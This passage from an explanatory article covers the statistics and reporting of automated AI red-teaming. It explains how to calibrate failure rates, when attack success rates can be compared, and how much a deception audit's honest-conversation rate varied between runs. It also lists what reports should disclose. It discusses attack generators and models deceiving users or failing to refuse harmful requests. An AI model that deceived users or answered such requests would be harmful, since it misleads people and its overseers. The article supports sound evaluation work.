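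A safety tester could apply the same idea to earlier targets. Suppose nine earlier models were tested on both human-written and generated inputs, and their failure rates on the human-written inputs were between 4 points lower and 7 points higher than on the generated ones. A new model fails on 12% of the generated inputs, with a margin of error of 2 points. Its failure rate on human-written inputs should then be between 6% and 21%. The chance that a tenth gap falls within the range of the first nine is 80%. Subtracting the 5% chance that the margin of error misses the true rate leaves at least 75% confidence in the 6% to 21% range. This calculation ignores sampling error in the nine gaps, which Tan and Zrnic's full method accounts for.

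The method requires that the new task could equally well have come anywhere among the past ones. A new model with a different kind of safety training might not meet that condition. Tan and Zrnic show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the condition fails, but a tester would seldom know by how much.

If two people write all 200 human inputs, the test depends on those two people's habits, and the formula for generators applies to writers too. A useful anchor needs many writers who resemble the target's users.

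### When can two failure rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to justify comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and both must measure those quantities accurately. They liken breaking the first condition to running a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Such a trial would not show which treatment is better, even with thousands of patients.

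The same problem arises when two developers test different models with different generators. If one reports a failure rate of 5% and the other 8%, the difference could come from the models, the generators or both. Gautam and colleagues treat their own tool as a new instrument whenever its auditor or judge changes, and hold that the new scores can't be compared with the old ones.

Using the same generator satisfies the first condition only if the seeds, success criterion and number of attempts also match. Even then, the second condition can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published dataset. They found one prompt that a model could not answer without clearly breaking the policy being tested, seven that were borderline and two that were harmless. If one generator turns more of its seeds into harmless questions than another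 does, the failure rates from the two generators measure different things. The judge may also make more mistakes on one generator's inputs, so people should label a sample of responses from every combination of generator and target.

A fair test should sometimes give different targets different inputs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says that grading should be the same for every model, but prompts may vary if the aim is to find the most that each model can do. The guidance excludes red-teaming, but the same distinction applies there. A tester looking for each target's worst behaviour could let every generator adapt to the target and report the highest failure rate. The tester must then use the same generators and the same number of attempts for every target,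 because the highest of eight rates tends to exceed the highest of four.

Even when a comparison is valid, the gap between two models may be too small to show which is safer. Fogliato and colleagues re-ran their deception audit of GPT-5.5 three times with nothing changed, and the model's rate of honest conversations ranged from 82% to 87%. Replacing Grok 4.3 with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user raised the rate from 82% to above 90%. They advise against treating a gap between systems as decisive if reasonable changes like this one shift the results by more.

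That rule is cautious when every target faces the same generators, because part of the shift may affect all targets equally. In the experiment by Alotaibi and colleagues, switching generators changed the 70B target's failure rate by up to 11 points, but the gap between the targets never changed by more than 4. It is better to compare the average gap with how much the gap varies across generators. A 3-point lead with every generator is more convincing than a 12-point lead with one generator and a 2-point deficit with the others.

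### What a report should disclose

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Of these, 94% included an acknowledgement of uncertainty, but it was typically a disclaimer rather than a calculation. They recommend recording the exact version of every model, the date of access, the settings, the full instructions and the judge's scoring rules. A name like "GPT-4" is not enough, because developers change the model that such a name refers to.

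For a test with generated inputs, readers also need to know:

- which model wrote, rewrote, filtered and judged the inputs and responses, and which of these models are related to a target;
- where the seeds came from and how the tester selected the final inputs;
- how many inputs each generator refused to write or failed to match to the seed, and how many audits broke down;
- each target's failure rate with each generator, with the number of inputs and the results of repeat sets;
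- whether the margin of error covers only these generators or also others that the tester might have used;
- how accurate the judge was for each generator and target, according to human labels.

The *ASSERT* tool keeps much of this in a single file that also runs the audit. The file for the deception test shows that Grok 4.3 wrote the scenarios and played the user, while GPT-5.5 was both the target and the judge. A reader can see the overlap at once, and another tester can replace one model and reuse the stages the change does not affect.

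Failure rates are also a poor guide to how often users will encounter harm unless the report relates them to real use. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of each kind of request that a model does not refuse by how common that kind is in WildChat. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and about twice that share, 4.9%, of those involving hate. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common, so the estimated chance that a query would be an unrefused request was about six times as high for hate as for self-harm.

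Publishing the inputs would let others check the evaluation, but developers could then train on them, and some inputs could help attackers. A tester can keep the inputs private and still publish the seeds' categories, the instructions that are safe to share, and the results for every combination. Because the procedure uses fresh sets of inputs, another tester with access to the seeds can repeat it without seeing the original inputs.
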